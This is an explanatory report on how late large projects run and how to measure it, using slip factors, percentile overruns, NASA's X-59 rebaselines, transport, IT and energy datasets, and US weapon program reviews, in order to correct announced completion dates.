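# How late large projects and research programs run, and how to correct announced technology dates

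## How schedule delay is measured

Schedule delay is the gap between the date a plan gives for finishing a piece of work and the date the work finishes. Most large construction projects, weapon programs and government science programs finish later than planned, and for decades auditors and academics have collected figures on how much later. When a government or company announces that a railway, a spacecraft or an AI system will be ready by a certain date, these figures can help people who have to plan around that date judge how late such projects usually are.

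Finished projects can supply an answer, but it depends a good deal on what people count and from when. The approved plan against which auditors measure delay is the *baseline*. Divide the actual duration by the planned duration, counting both from the day someone made the plan, and the result is the *slip factor*. A slip factor of 1.5 means that the work took half as long again as planned. *Schedule overrun* is the slip factor minus one, as a percentage, so 1.5 becomes 50%. Five invented projects show how the measures differ:

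| Project | Planned years | Actual years | Years late | Slip factor | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| C | 10 | 13 | 3 | 1.3 | 30% |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 100% |
| E | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5.0 | 400% |

Project C finished three years late and project D two, but D's delay was far larger in proportion to its plan, because it took twice as long as planned. Correcting a new date requires the proportional delay, since a three-year delay on a ten-year plan is a poor guide to how late a two-year plan will run. This method assumes that delay grows roughly in step with the length of the plan. That seems reasonable for plans of several years but less so for very short ones, where a single delay of a few months produces a very large slip factor.

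The *median*, or middle, slip factor of the five projects is 1.3. Forecasters also call this the *P50*, the value that half of the projects did not exceed. The *P80* is 2.0, since four of the five projects took no more than twice their planned time. The *mean* is 2.1, higher than the P80, but it would be about 1.4 without project E. A distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme cases are common enough to dominate the mean, as project E does here.

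Real projects show a similar skew, at least in cost. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, cites Odeck's study of 620 Norwegian road projects, where the mean cost overrun was 7.88% and the median 1.96%. Chapman prefers the median and remarks that a researcher who wanted to stress poor performance would pick the mean. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who has assembled some of the most cited data on large projects, instead lets the client choose the level of certainty, as he told Forster (2018) in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. For a single very large project that is usually the P80, though one client wanted the P95. He uses the P50 mostly for owners of many projects, whose overruns and underruns should balance.

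That last step looks doubtful when the distribution of delays has a fat tail. Someone who owned all five invented projects and allowed 1.3 times the planned duration for each would have set aside about 31 years in total, but the work took 38.

### One aircraft and several delays

NASA's Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, the X-59, is an experimental aircraft that Lockheed Martin built to fly faster than sound without the usual loud boom. It first flew on 28 October 2025 (FlightGlobal, 2025). How late that was depends on which planned date is used. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the space agency's major projects by the US Government Accountability Office, the flight came a month later than NASA had expected the year before, a year after a revised baseline of October 2024, and more than three and a half years after the original baseline of January 2022.

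Calculating a slip factor also requires each plan's start date. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Low-Boom Flight Demonstrator Project* (2020) reports that the project passed its approval review in late October 2018 and started work under the original baseline on 9 November. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) gives January 2024 for the second baseline. The second was a *rebaseline*, the official replacement of one baseline by a later one, after which measured delay restarts from zero.

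| Plan | Counted from | Planned first flight | Planned months | Actual months | Months late | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | Nov 2018 | Jan 2022 | 38 | 83 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Rebaseline | Jan 2024 | Oct 2024 | 9 | 21 | 12 | 2.3 |
| Old start, new date | Nov 2018 | Oct 2024 | 71 | 83 | 12 | 1.2 |

Measured against the rebaselined date, the delay falls from 45 months to 12, but the slip factor barely changes. By January 2024 Lockheed Martin had assembled and painted the aircraft, yet the project still overran the plan for its last nine months by roughly the same proportion as the 2018 plan. One project can't establish a general rule, and a month either way noticeably changes the result for so short a plan. Still, the pattern is a reason not to trust a revised date merely because it is newer. The last row shows how easily combining the latest official date with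 the original start can mislead, since it gives a slip factor of 1.2 and makes the project look almost punctual.

When NASA (2018) announced the baseline, it publicly promised a first flight "in just three years". That matches November 2021, the internal target to which NASA held the project's managers, which was two months earlier than the January 2022 date it committed to with Congress. Measured against the announced date, the slip factor is 2.3.

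NASA does not rebaseline after every delay. According to GAO, a six-month slip in a major milestone can require the agency to revise its plans and report to Congress, but the old baseline stands. NASA rebaselines a project when its development cost exceeds the baseline by 30% or more, or when a senior official decides that other events justify it. A cost overrun can therefore reset the date against which schedule delay is measured. The X-59 was 44% over its cost baseline when NASA rebaselined it, and GAO says this would have happened sooner if Lockheed Martin had not paid for some of the work itself.

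### What the averages leave out

A cancelled project has no actual duration, so it can't be included in an average of slip factors. NASA's Space Launch System Block 1B, a version of the agency's Moon rocket with an upgraded upper stage, was still within its schedule baseline in early 2026, with one month of reserve left. NASA then cancelled it, partly because its cost and schedule performance was getting worse, and GAO will exclude it from future totals. Troubled projects are presumably more likely to be cancelled than healthy ones, so the remaining projects look better than the whole group.

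The effect can be large. Suppose we add a cancelled project to the five invented ones. The median slip factor of the finished projects stays at 1.3, but the slip factor by which 80% of all projects have finished rises from 2.0 to 5.0, because the four projects finished by 2.0 are only 67% of the six.

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) describes a milder bias in the same direction. Managers of projects that went badly have a reason to withhold their data, and those who release data can often choose the most flattering of several estimates.

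Projects still under way cause a different error, because their reported delay is still growing. After the review that followed the X-59's baseline, for example, NASA called the project "on schedule" for a flight in 2021. NASA slides from late 2020 put the flight in summer 2022, about half a year behind the baseline. By 2024 the expected delay was 33 months, 17 of them added within a single year, and the final delay was 45 months. A table of delays compiled in 2020 would have included only a small part of the X-59's final delay.

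A portfolio with many young projects looks more punctual than it is, because new projects seldom report delay in their first year of development, as GAO notes. GAO also notes that NASA's total will lose 6.5 years of delay when the X-59 and one satellite leave the portfolio, although no project will have become faster. Counting only finished projects only partly corrects this bias, because among recently started projects the quick ones finish first. It is safer to use projects that began long enough ago for nearly all of them to have been completed or cancelled.

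A project can also meet its date in name only, because its goal has changed. Artemis III was originally meant to return astronauts to the surface of the Moon. In February 2026, NASA gave the name to a new mission without a landing and moved the first landing to Artemis IV, planned for early 2028. The change may well be sensible engineering; NASA's stated aims were more frequent launches and less risk. But comparing the planned and actual dates of Artemis III would no longer measure the delay to the landing.

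The X-59 has a version of this problem. Its purpose is to collect the public's reactions to quieter supersonic flight for an international committee on aircraft noise, which meets every three years. In 2020, the NASA Office of Inspector General gave the 2025 meeting as the target. By 2024, GAO reported that the mission would also miss the 2028 meeting and was aiming for 2031. First flight slipped by less than four years, but the target for delivering the data on public reactions slipped by six.

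### Why projects run late

The best-known explanation is the *planning fallacy*, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Planners usually take an inside view, which means they list the steps of their own project, estimate each one and add them up. They leave out steps nobody has thought of, and their estimates tend to be close to how long each step takes when things go well. Planners who take an outside view ignore the steps and look at how long similar projects took. The X-59 fits this account closely. GAO cites NASA documents that attribute the delay to overly optimistic planning and a contractor who consistently underestimated the time to the next milestone. Nearly every planned activity in integration and testing needed some rework, which plans built from a list of tasks rarely include.

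Planners may also knowingly give a date earlier than the likely one, which academics call strategic misrepresentation. Projects compete for approval and money, and a shorter schedule and lower price give a proposal an advantage, so an honest planner risks losing to a dishonest one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite planners who have said on the record that they deliberately underestimated costs to get projects approved. If this is the main cause, training planners to forecast better will not help much, because they already know the likely date.

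The third explanation is change of scope. Between approval and completion, owners add requirements, regulators ask for more tests, and engineers discover what the design involves. Part of the delay is then time spent on work that the plan never covered. NASA added tests to the X-59 contract after the award, but they accounted for only three weeks of the latest delay, against 17 months in all, so added scope explains little in this case.

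### The dispute over baselines and causes

Researchers are in a bad-tempered dispute over which of these causes dominates and which baseline to measure from. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked a 2002 paper in which Flyvbjerg and two co-authors attributed underestimates of cost in 258 transport projects to delusion or deception. The dispute is about cost, but the argument over baselines applies equally to time.

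Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui object that no standard fixes how detailed an estimate must be at that point, that practice differs between countries and decades, and that starting so early inflates the overrun. They would measure from the award of the construction contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is right for judging whether contractors deliver what they bid, but judging whether the people who approved a project had sound information requires the budget at the decision to build, because no later estimate could have informed them. They add that the real commitment often comes well before the formal one, which would make their own figures too low.

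Flyvbjerg's side is right on this point. Under the rule in the reply, someone relying on an announced date should measure delay from the day of the announcement, regardless of the official baseline. For the X-59, that could be April 2018, when NASA awarded the construction contract and said it would have the aircraft by the end of 2021. The formal baseline came seven months later.

The two sides also disagree about how common overruns are. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, in which 66% of 836 transport projects came in on or under budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply persuasively that the study assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects that lacked early cost data. Of the 51 projects whose data the study's researchers had collected by hand, 65% overran, by 52% on average.

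Chapman is harder to dismiss because he uses Flyvbjerg's own baseline. Across all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed from 2001 to 2016, he found a typical cost overrun of 2.4%, with 42% of schemes on or under budget. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme cost 6% less than its estimate, which he attributes mainly to better estimating, tougher appraisal and changes in procurement. An early baseline evidently does not produce large overruns by itself. Chapman concedes that one agency may be untypical, and his figures cover only cost. He also complains that outsiders cannot check Flyvbjerg's database, whereas his own list of schemes is public. Flyvbjerg's side says its sources often insist on confidentiality.

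Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui call "error or lie" a false choice between causes because it leaves out complexity and changes of scope, and say the 2002 paper never examined anyone's motives. Flyvbjerg replies, in Forster, that scope changes in project after project, so the root cause is that planners keep underestimating those changes. A second exchange resolved little of the dispute. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, now with Lavagnon Ika, cited Ika's study of 161 projects. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On De-bunking "Fake News" in the Post-Truth Era*, objected that the study relied on supervisors' recollections, scored from 1 to 7, and counted any score of 4 or more as success. They also complained that their opponents had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered and had quietly corrected the other.

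Flyvbjerg's side has the stronger statistics, but its case on causes is weaker than its tone suggests. A distribution skewed towards overrun shows that the errors are not random, but optimism, lying and unplanned growth in scope would all skew it the same way. If every failure to foresee a change counts as bias, it is hard to see what evidence could favour the other explanation. In *Bias versus error*, Ika, Pinto and colleagues, including Love (2022), consider both bias and error as reasons why projects fall short, which seems more defensible.

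The cause matters less for forecasting than the heated debate over it suggests. If scope keeps growing at a similar rate, the durations of finished projects already include that growth, so a forecast based on them will include it too, whatever the cause. The cause does matter once planners know that their estimates will be corrected. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the example of contractors who underestimate by 20% because they expect a 25% uplift, a standard percentage added to every estimate. Since 0.8 times 1.25 is 1, the corrected figure equals an honest estimate with no uplift.

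## Delays in transport, building, IT and energy projects

The quality of a standard uplift depends on the finished projects used to calculate it. Britain has used such uplifts for the cost of transport projects since 2004, and the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) added figures for delay. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled the delay figures from an international database that includes Flyvbjerg's records. It measured the time from final approval, when the owner decides to build, to the actual opening.

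| Type of project | Projects | Share late | Mean overrun | Median overrun | P80 overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 6 in 10 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 28% | 0% | 58% |

The typical IT project finished on time, and the typical building, bridge or tunnel was about 5% late. But one building project in five overran by more than 68%, the highest 80th percentile (P80) in the table. A planner who wants an 80% chance of meeting a date would therefore have to add far more time than the typical project needed. A railway planned to take ten years would take 12 years with the median overrun and about 16 with the P80 overrun.

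Oxford Global Projects calculated these means only from results between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out about seven rail projects and 66 IT projects at each end. Cutting both ends equally lowers the mean, because a project can run late by any amount but can't save more than its planned duration. If the slowest 5% of the IT projects took five times as long as planned and the fastest 5% took half as long, the mean overrun for all the IT projects would be about 43%, not 28%.

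The consultants trimmed the means because a few extreme projects would otherwise have produced very large uplifts. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, a review for the same department, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) objected that extreme projects are an important part of the risk. They suggested removing results only where an extreme value points to faulty data. That seems right for owners of many projects, since some of their projects will be extreme. The reviewers found the consultants' analysis rigorous on the whole but could not repeat it because the data are confidential.

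Published figures for rail delays also seem to depend a good deal on which projects are in the sample. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) gives a mean delay of 48% for rail projects and says 80% ran late, while the 2020 table has 28% and six in ten. Trimming could account for some of the gap between the means, but it does not affect the share of projects that ran late, so the two samples must differ considerably. For roads, both reports give a mean of 20% and about seven in ten late.

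The 36 British IT projects with schedule data overran by 78% on average, with a median of 51% and a P80 of 140%. Their median overrun is nearly as high as the worldwide P80. The choice of reference class can therefore matter a lot, since the worldwide P80 extends a two-year plan to 3.2 years and the British P80 extends it to 4.8.

It is unclear which figure a British planner should use. Oxford Global Projects requires at least 20 projects for a reference class, and it had schedule data for 36 British IT projects. But it had cost data for 171, and those overran their budgets by only 9% on average, with a median overrun of zero. The 36 with schedule data may therefore have been unusually large or troubled. De Reyck and colleagues recommended a proper comparison of British and foreign IT projects. Until somebody does one, the British figures are a reason to doubt that half of all government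 IT projects finish on time, but they are not a precise forecast.

### Plans made at earlier stages

A British transport project passes through three approvals, known as the strategic outline, outline and full business cases. One would expect dates set at the first approval to slip by more than dates set at the last, because the planners know less. Oxford Global Projects reported the same median delay at all three. For rail it is 20% whichever approval serves as the baseline. Only the tail changes:

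| P80 schedule overrun | Strategic outline case | Outline case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 73% | 78% | 61% |
| Roads | 69% | 74% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 52% | 57% | 40% |
| Buildings | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| IT | 70% | 70% | 58% |

The consultants had not expected this and offered three explanations. Much of the risk lies in construction, so planning beforehand does little to reduce it. Planners also tend to adjust their first estimate only slightly, so its optimism carries through to the final plan. Finally, major changes of scope affect only a minority of projects, so they show up in the tail of the distribution and not in the typical project.

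These explanations are plausible, but the schedule figures are suspiciously regular. Moving from the full to the outline case adds exactly 17 percentage points to the P80 of every project type except IT, where it adds 12. Moving from the outline to the strategic outline case adds another 12 points for all five types. The same increases of 17 and 12 points appear in the British figures, even for a group of only seven road projects. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree this closely. The consultants seem to have estimated one adjustment for all types and applied it to each. If so, the table contains much less evidence about early plans than its size suggests.

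De Reyck and colleagues also noticed that some values in the accompanying spreadsheet for roads at the outline stage appeared to be formulas based on the final-stage results, and that several values for the two earlier stages matched to 13 decimal places. They compared the constant median with British rail costs, where the median overrun was 40% at the first planning stage, 60% at the second and about zero at the later three. The comparison is imperfect because the later estimates already included an allowance for risk, but the reviewers thought the rail data contradicted the consultants' result.

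It is also odd that the P80 for time is lower at the earliest stage than at the middle one. The cost figures fall as planning advances, as expected, with the P80 for rail going from 121% to 77% and then 60%.

Even if the median percentage overrun is constant, a date set earlier will be off by more months, because the percentage applies to a longer planned duration. For example, if a railway is due to open ten years after its outline business case is approved and seven years after its full business case is, a 20% overrun is 24 months measured from the first approval and about 17 months measured from the second.

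### Power plants, dams and transmission lines

Delay varies far more between energy technologies than between roads and railways. *Beyond economies of scale* (2025), by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University, covers 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. Its best-known result is an average cost overrun of 40%. Hurley, who summarized the study for the university, wrote that the average project also took almost two years longer than planned. pv magazine combined the two figures and reported that construction takes 40% longer than planned, but a two-year delay is 40% only if construction was planned to take five years.

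The table below compares their delays by technology with those Flyvbjerg and Budzier report. The delays in months come from pv magazine and the 2025 percentages from Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*.

| Technology | Mean delay, Sovacool and Ryu | Mean schedule overrun, Sovacool and Ryu | Mean schedule overrun, Flyvbjerg and Budzier | Share late, Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
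| Nuclear | 35 months | 64% | 65% | 93% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 27 months | – | 42% | 80% |
| Geothermal | 11 months | 59% | – | – |
| Coal, oil and gas | – | – | 36% | 76% |
| Wind | – | – | 22% | 64% |
| Transmission lines | about 1 month at most | – | 8% | 12% |
| Solar | about 1 month at most | near zero | 0% | 22% |

Geothermal plants overrun their planned schedules by almost as large a percentage as nuclear plants, although their average delay is less than a third as long. Dividing the average delay by the average percentage overrun suggests that geothermal plants were planned to take roughly a year and a half, and nuclear plants roughly four and a half years.

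Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figures for nuclear plants are close to those in the 2025 study, and both studies give an average delay of 27 months for dams. Both teams collected records of past projects from around the world and probably included many of the same ones, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, found a mean slip factor of 1.51 for 401 clean energy and industrial projects finished since 1980. The mean was 1.39 without nuclear plants, and also 1.39 for all projects finished since 2000. The 40% in pv magazine came from the wrong column, but it is close to these two figures for time. Hydrogen plants that split water with electricity had the largest delays and solar plants the smallest.

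Greig and colleagues attribute the solar record to standard designs, modular equipment and site work that resembles manufacturing. Flyvbjerg makes the same argument in Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. He argues that people are bad at getting things right the first time, so it helps to build the same thing many times. He ranks technologies by cost overrun, but schedule data show a similar pattern. Factories also make trains in series, and the 2020 data from Oxford Global Projects include 20 train purchases outside Britain, of which only two in ten arrived late.

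The good solar figures from Greig and colleagues count only the time after the final investment decision, when investors commit the money to build. The 20 senior energy executives they interviewed said that the work before this decision usually takes about as long as construction and commissioning. According to Power Magazine, solar and wind projects in the United States now wait five years or more for a grid connection, up from two years in 2008. A solar company can therefore build on schedule and still deliver power years after the date it first announced. Greig and colleagues also cite a study of more than ten thousand renewable projects, which found that delays have grown worse this century.

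Records of dam delays go back further than most. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 dams with walls higher than 15 metres, built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. It measures delay over the period from approval by the main financiers and decision-makers to full commercial operation, and concludes that large dams take too long to build to help in an urgent energy shortage. Flyvbjerg and Budzier later enlarged the hydroelectric part of the sample from 186 dams to 274. Among the 249 with schedule data, the median overrun was 27% and the mean was 42%. Overruns had not improved over sixty years. Canadian dams were only 13% late on average, but there were just 19 of them.

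In one of their cases, the project's own risk analysis greatly underestimated the possible delay. In 2004, Ontario Power Generation approved a ten-kilometre water tunnel at Niagara for completion in autumn 2009. The plan included a 36-week reserve for the tunnelling contract, which was supposed to give 90% certainty of finishing on time. The tunnel opened in March 2013, 42 months late, with a slip factor of about 1.7.

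Nuclear plants have the worst delays of the technologies with a large sample, and recent plants have done no better. Georgia's regulators approved two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in 2009, and Georgia Power planned to have them running in 2016 and 2017. They entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, after about twice the planned time. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expect the next two reactors of this design to cost much less because the design is now complete and the workforce has experience. Those reactors might also be quicker to build for the same reasons. But Sovacool and Ryu found that learning reduced overruns in solar and wind projects after 1976 and not in nuclear ones, because nuclear designs and safety requirements grew more complex faster than builders learned.

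### How many projects finish on time

The most quoted figures about large projects are much worse than those from most of these samples. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) wrote that about one in ten projects costing a billion dollars or more is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. He multiplied the three to get one success in a thousand. His "iron law of megaprojects" is that they run over budget and over time, over and over again.

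His evidence for the first figure, that nine out of ten such projects overrun, concerns only cost. For schedules, he gives only a preliminary average delay of 45% for dams, and no share of projects finished on time. He presents the one-in-ten figure as approximate and adds that two in ten would still be dismal. In the samples above, only nuclear plants had an on-time share as low as one in ten, at 7%. The share was 20% for dams, about 30% for roads and 88% for transmission lines. Many of those projects cost less than a billion dollars, though, so the very largest may do worse.

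The multiplication is also doubtful because it assumes that a project on budget is no more likely than any other to be on schedule. Flyvbjerg himself reports that each extra year of construction is associated with a further 4.6 percentage points of cost overrun. If good results tend to occur in the same projects, more than one project in a thousand will achieve all three, rising to one in ten if they always do.

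*How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives later figures. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, they found that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, and that fewer than 1% meet their budget and schedule and also deliver their promised benefits. The book draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields, but the number with usable schedules may be much smaller. In the 2020 study for the Department for Transport, fewer than 2,000 of some 7,000 projects had usable schedules, and two thirds of those were IT projects.

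The 91.5% counts projects that missed their budget, their schedule or both, so the share that finished late could be much lower. In the 2020 data, seven in ten rail projects exceeded their budgets and six in ten their schedules. If cost and schedule overruns were unrelated, only 12% of rail projects would have met both targets, even though 40% finished on time. For roads, the same calculation gives 6%, with 30% on time. Readers judging an announced date should therefore not use the combined figure. Two other figures in the same review, a mean overrun of 62% and an average of 447% for the worst IT projects, measure cost rather than delay.

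The *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), which the Boston Consulting Group prepared for the government of Victoria, Australia, contains a similar confusion. It says that 86% of large transport projects suffer cost or schedule overruns, but cites Flyvbjerg's 2002 paper, which is about underestimated costs.

The consultants' own data are more favourable. Of 139 large road and rail projects in 14 countries, 32% finished more than six months late. The average overrun was 12% for all the projects and 35% for the late ones. Of 186 hospitals, schools and prisons, 30% were late, and the average overrun was 9%. The baseline is the first public commitment to the project, which suits readers of announcements.

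The Boston consultants' figures differ from Flyvbjerg's partly because they define lateness differently. On a four-year road project, the median delay of 11% in the 2020 table is about five months, which the consultants would have counted as on time. But this grace period cannot explain why their average overrun was only 12%, when Oxford Global Projects found 20% for roads and 28% for rail, even after trimming. The choice of projects probably matters too. The consultants dropped 187 of 566 completed projects because too little had been published about them, and those may include many of the worst. They also measured from the announcement, which lengthens the planned duration, so the same number of months late is a smaller percentage.

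### Extreme delays and extreme costs

Large projects have a reputation for occasional disasters, but most of the evidence concerns cost. In the few samples that measure both cost and time, very large schedule overruns appear to be rarer and less extreme than very large cost overruns. Among Flyvbjerg and Budzier's dams, the largest cost overrun was 5,142% and the largest schedule overrun 402%. Under a common statistical rule that flags results far above the 75th percentile, 10% of the dams were outliers on cost and 6% on time. The threshold for an outlier was an overrun of 207% on cost and 127% on time.

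IT projects in the 2020 data show a similar difference. Their P80 overrun was 58% for time and 50% for cost, but their trimmed mean overrun was 28% for time and 42% for cost. Both medians were zero, so the higher mean for cost probably comes from overruns beyond the P80, although the cost figures cover four times as many projects.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) fits a *power law* to the largest cost overruns in a dataset of 4,677 IT projects. Under a power law, the share of projects that cost more than *x* times their budget is proportional to *x* raised to the power −(α − 1), so a lower α means that extreme overruns are more common. The study estimates α at 2.3 for projects that cost more than twice their budget.

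The tail is so fat that about 41% of the projects in it that pass a given multiple of their budget go on to pass twice that multiple. Those that pass a given multiple end up, on average, at 4.3 times that multiple. With α below 3, the variance of the cost overruns is infinite, so a few new cases can greatly change any average taken from past projects. A forecaster can't apply these figures to delays without fitting schedule data separately.

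These numbers are rough. Projects that cost more than ten times their budget are even more common than the fitted curve predicts. Only 29 of the 367 firms contacted agreed to share data, although US government agencies supplied data on about half of the projects under freedom of information law. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which the researchers think would have made the results worse.

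Cost overruns are a poor guide to which projects have extreme delays. Among the dams, 6% were outliers on delay, 10% were outliers on cost, and about 2% were outliers on both. That overlap is larger than the 0.6% expected by chance, but two thirds of the dams with extreme delays did not have extreme cost overruns.

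## Delays in weapon programs

The most expensive American weapons pass through a standard series of reviews, so their delays are easier to compare than those of most civil projects. *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) describes the usual order. A major program normally starts at milestone B, when the Department of Defense approves full engineering of the system. At milestone C, officials review the design and allow production in small numbers. Testing follows, and if the results are good enough, the program reaches *initial operational capability* (IOC), when the weapon is first usable in its minimum form. This typically means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Upgrades to existing weapons often skip the early steps and start at milestone C.

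GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 75 major programs. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability (IOC) took an average of 132 months from program start. Another 17 had not reached it and were expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 had no IOC date or a classified one.

These figures are total durations, not delays. A program that took 149 months counts the same whether it was planned to take 149 months or half that. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is therefore wrong, although the article quotes GAO correctly. Dividing 149 by 132 doesn't give a slip factor either, because the two averages cover different programs.

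### Planned and actual durations

Pentagon analysts compared the planned and actual durations of 93 programs, some of them parts of larger ones, that had reached initial operational capability (IOC) by the end of 2018. According to Hastings, Houston and Joseph (2019), in *Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System*, the original plans averaged 5.1 years and the programs took 6.8, an overrun of 33%. The overrun was 36% for programs that started at milestone B and 16% for those that started at milestone C, as one would expect, since the latter were planned later. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, took the longest, at 21.2 years.

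The 33% appears to compare average durations, which gives long programs more weight than short ones. The median planned duration was 4.8 years and the median actual duration was 6.8 years. Their ratio of 1.4 is not the median slip factor, because the program with the median planned duration may not be the one with the median actual duration.

Dwyer's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a median. *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate median for programs started in each decade. All three studies count from milestone B, though the first two sometimes count from milestone C.

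| Study | Programs | Mean overrun | Median overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings and colleagues | 93 past IOC | 33% | – |
| Dwyer | More than 200, past IOC or started before fiscal year 2015 | 31% | 15% |
| Jones and colleagues | 120, including some not yet at IOC | about 25% | 8% to 24%, depending on the decade |

The three teams drew on the same Pentagon reports to Congress, so their samples overlap heavily and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the typical program appears to overrun by about 15 to 25%, similar to the median of 20% for railways. Mean overruns for weapon programs are far below the 65% for nuclear plants. Weapon programs thus have a worse reputation for delay than these figures justify.

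But the figures leave out delays before and after the period they measure. That period starts at milestone B, often after years of preliminary work, and ends at initial operational capability (IOC), when a minimally usable weapon is ready. The F-35 fighter had reached IOC by 2016, yet the Pentagon completed the original development program only in March 2024, more than a decade late according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

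Jones and colleagues found no statistically significant change in schedule overruns since the 1970s. The median overrun was 20 or 21% for programs started in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, and 8% for those started in the 2010s. The last figure will probably rise, since 23 of the 25 programs from that decade were still reporting to Congress. Hastings and colleagues found smaller overruns among recently started programs, but their sample included only programs that had reached initial operational capability, so it left out slow recent programs that had not.

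A single program can change such statistics a lot. Jones and colleagues report an overrun of about 240% for a program to buy mine-resistant vehicles. Leaving it out halves the mean overrun for completed programs started in the 2000s, from 34% to 17%. In the data of Hastings and colleagues, the same program took 0.7 years. That is shorter than any planned duration in their sample, so by their dates the program must have finished early. The two teams evidently used different start or end dates.

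The formula that Jones and colleagues printed divides the delay by the actual duration, not the planned one, which would keep every overrun below 100%. They probably divided by the planned duration, since they report an overrun of 240%. If they did follow the formula, a median overrun of 21% would mean a slip factor of 1.27 instead of 1.21.

### Ambitious plans

A shorter plan can raise the slip factor even when the work gets faster. Hastings and colleagues found a larger percentage overrun than the Pentagon had reported in 2016, although the median actual duration had fallen from 7.6 years to 6.8. The overrun grew because planned durations had fallen by more.

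Dwyer tested whether ambitious plans overrun more by comparing each plan with the average duration for weapons of the same type. The resulting equation predicts an overrun of about 25% for a plan of average length, 26% for one 10% shorter, and 31% for one half as long. Optimism measured this way explains only about 3% of the variation in overruns.

The same equation implies that a program planned to take half the usual time would finish in about two thirds of the usual time. Programs with shorter plans may be developing simpler weapons, and the relationship is too weak to support a precise forecast. Still, it is a reason to multiply a program's planned duration by a typical slip factor rather than use the average duration of programs for similar weapons.

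### Official dates and interim milestones

A program's official IOC date can stay the same long after the work has fallen behind. In its 2025 review, GAO found six programs that had delayed IOC by a year or more since the previous one. In 2026 it found two, but eight more programs had delayed tests or reviews that must come before IOC, and six were still working out a new IOC date. GAO's 12-year average leaves out those six, and GAO expects the average to rise.

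Past delays suggest that many of the remaining dates will slip. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson 2026), a summary of GAO's 2025 review, reports that 24 of 30 programs that had not reached initial operational capability had already delayed it since their first full estimate. The six programs with the largest recent delays had all reported delays before.

The Columbia-class submarine shows how far an official date can differ from the state of the work. Its date for initial operational capability had moved by six months, but the program estimated that the first submarine was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

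Interim milestones, the tests and reviews on the way to IOC, can therefore give an earlier warning. Suppose a plan puts the start of operational testing at month 60 and IOC at month 84. Testing starts at month 75, but the official IOC date does not change. The program now has nine months for work planned to take 24. IOC will come at month 99 if that work takes as long as planned, or at month 105 if it overruns by the same 25% as the earlier work. A reasonable forecast is therefore month 99 to 105, unless the program can explain how it will save the time.

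A program that falls behind may keep its completion date by doing less testing. The Air Force's project to add sensors to the F-22 fighter moved its first flight test from March to May 2026 after a component failure, but kept its completion date of September 2026 by shortening the flight tests. The Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile program cut its planned flights from seven to five and still had almost no margin left in its schedule. Officials told GAO that if a significant failure occurred, the program would probably be unable to complete all five in time. Cutting tests also raises the chance that engineers will find faults later, when repairs take longer.

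The F-22 project also had an official date that the Air Force doubted. The first sets of sensors were supposed to be fielded by fiscal year 2028, but program officials say the Air Force recognized at the start that 2029 was the best date it could support. They now expect June 2029, in line with that internal estimate.

A late interim milestone can also cause a longer delay later. Contractors finished the first satellite of a new missile-warning system in January 2026, four months late. But its launch moved from late 2025 to October 2026 at the earliest because the Space Force's launch schedule was crowded, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). A project that depends on a shared launch site, test range or laboratory may lose its place in the queue after a small delay.

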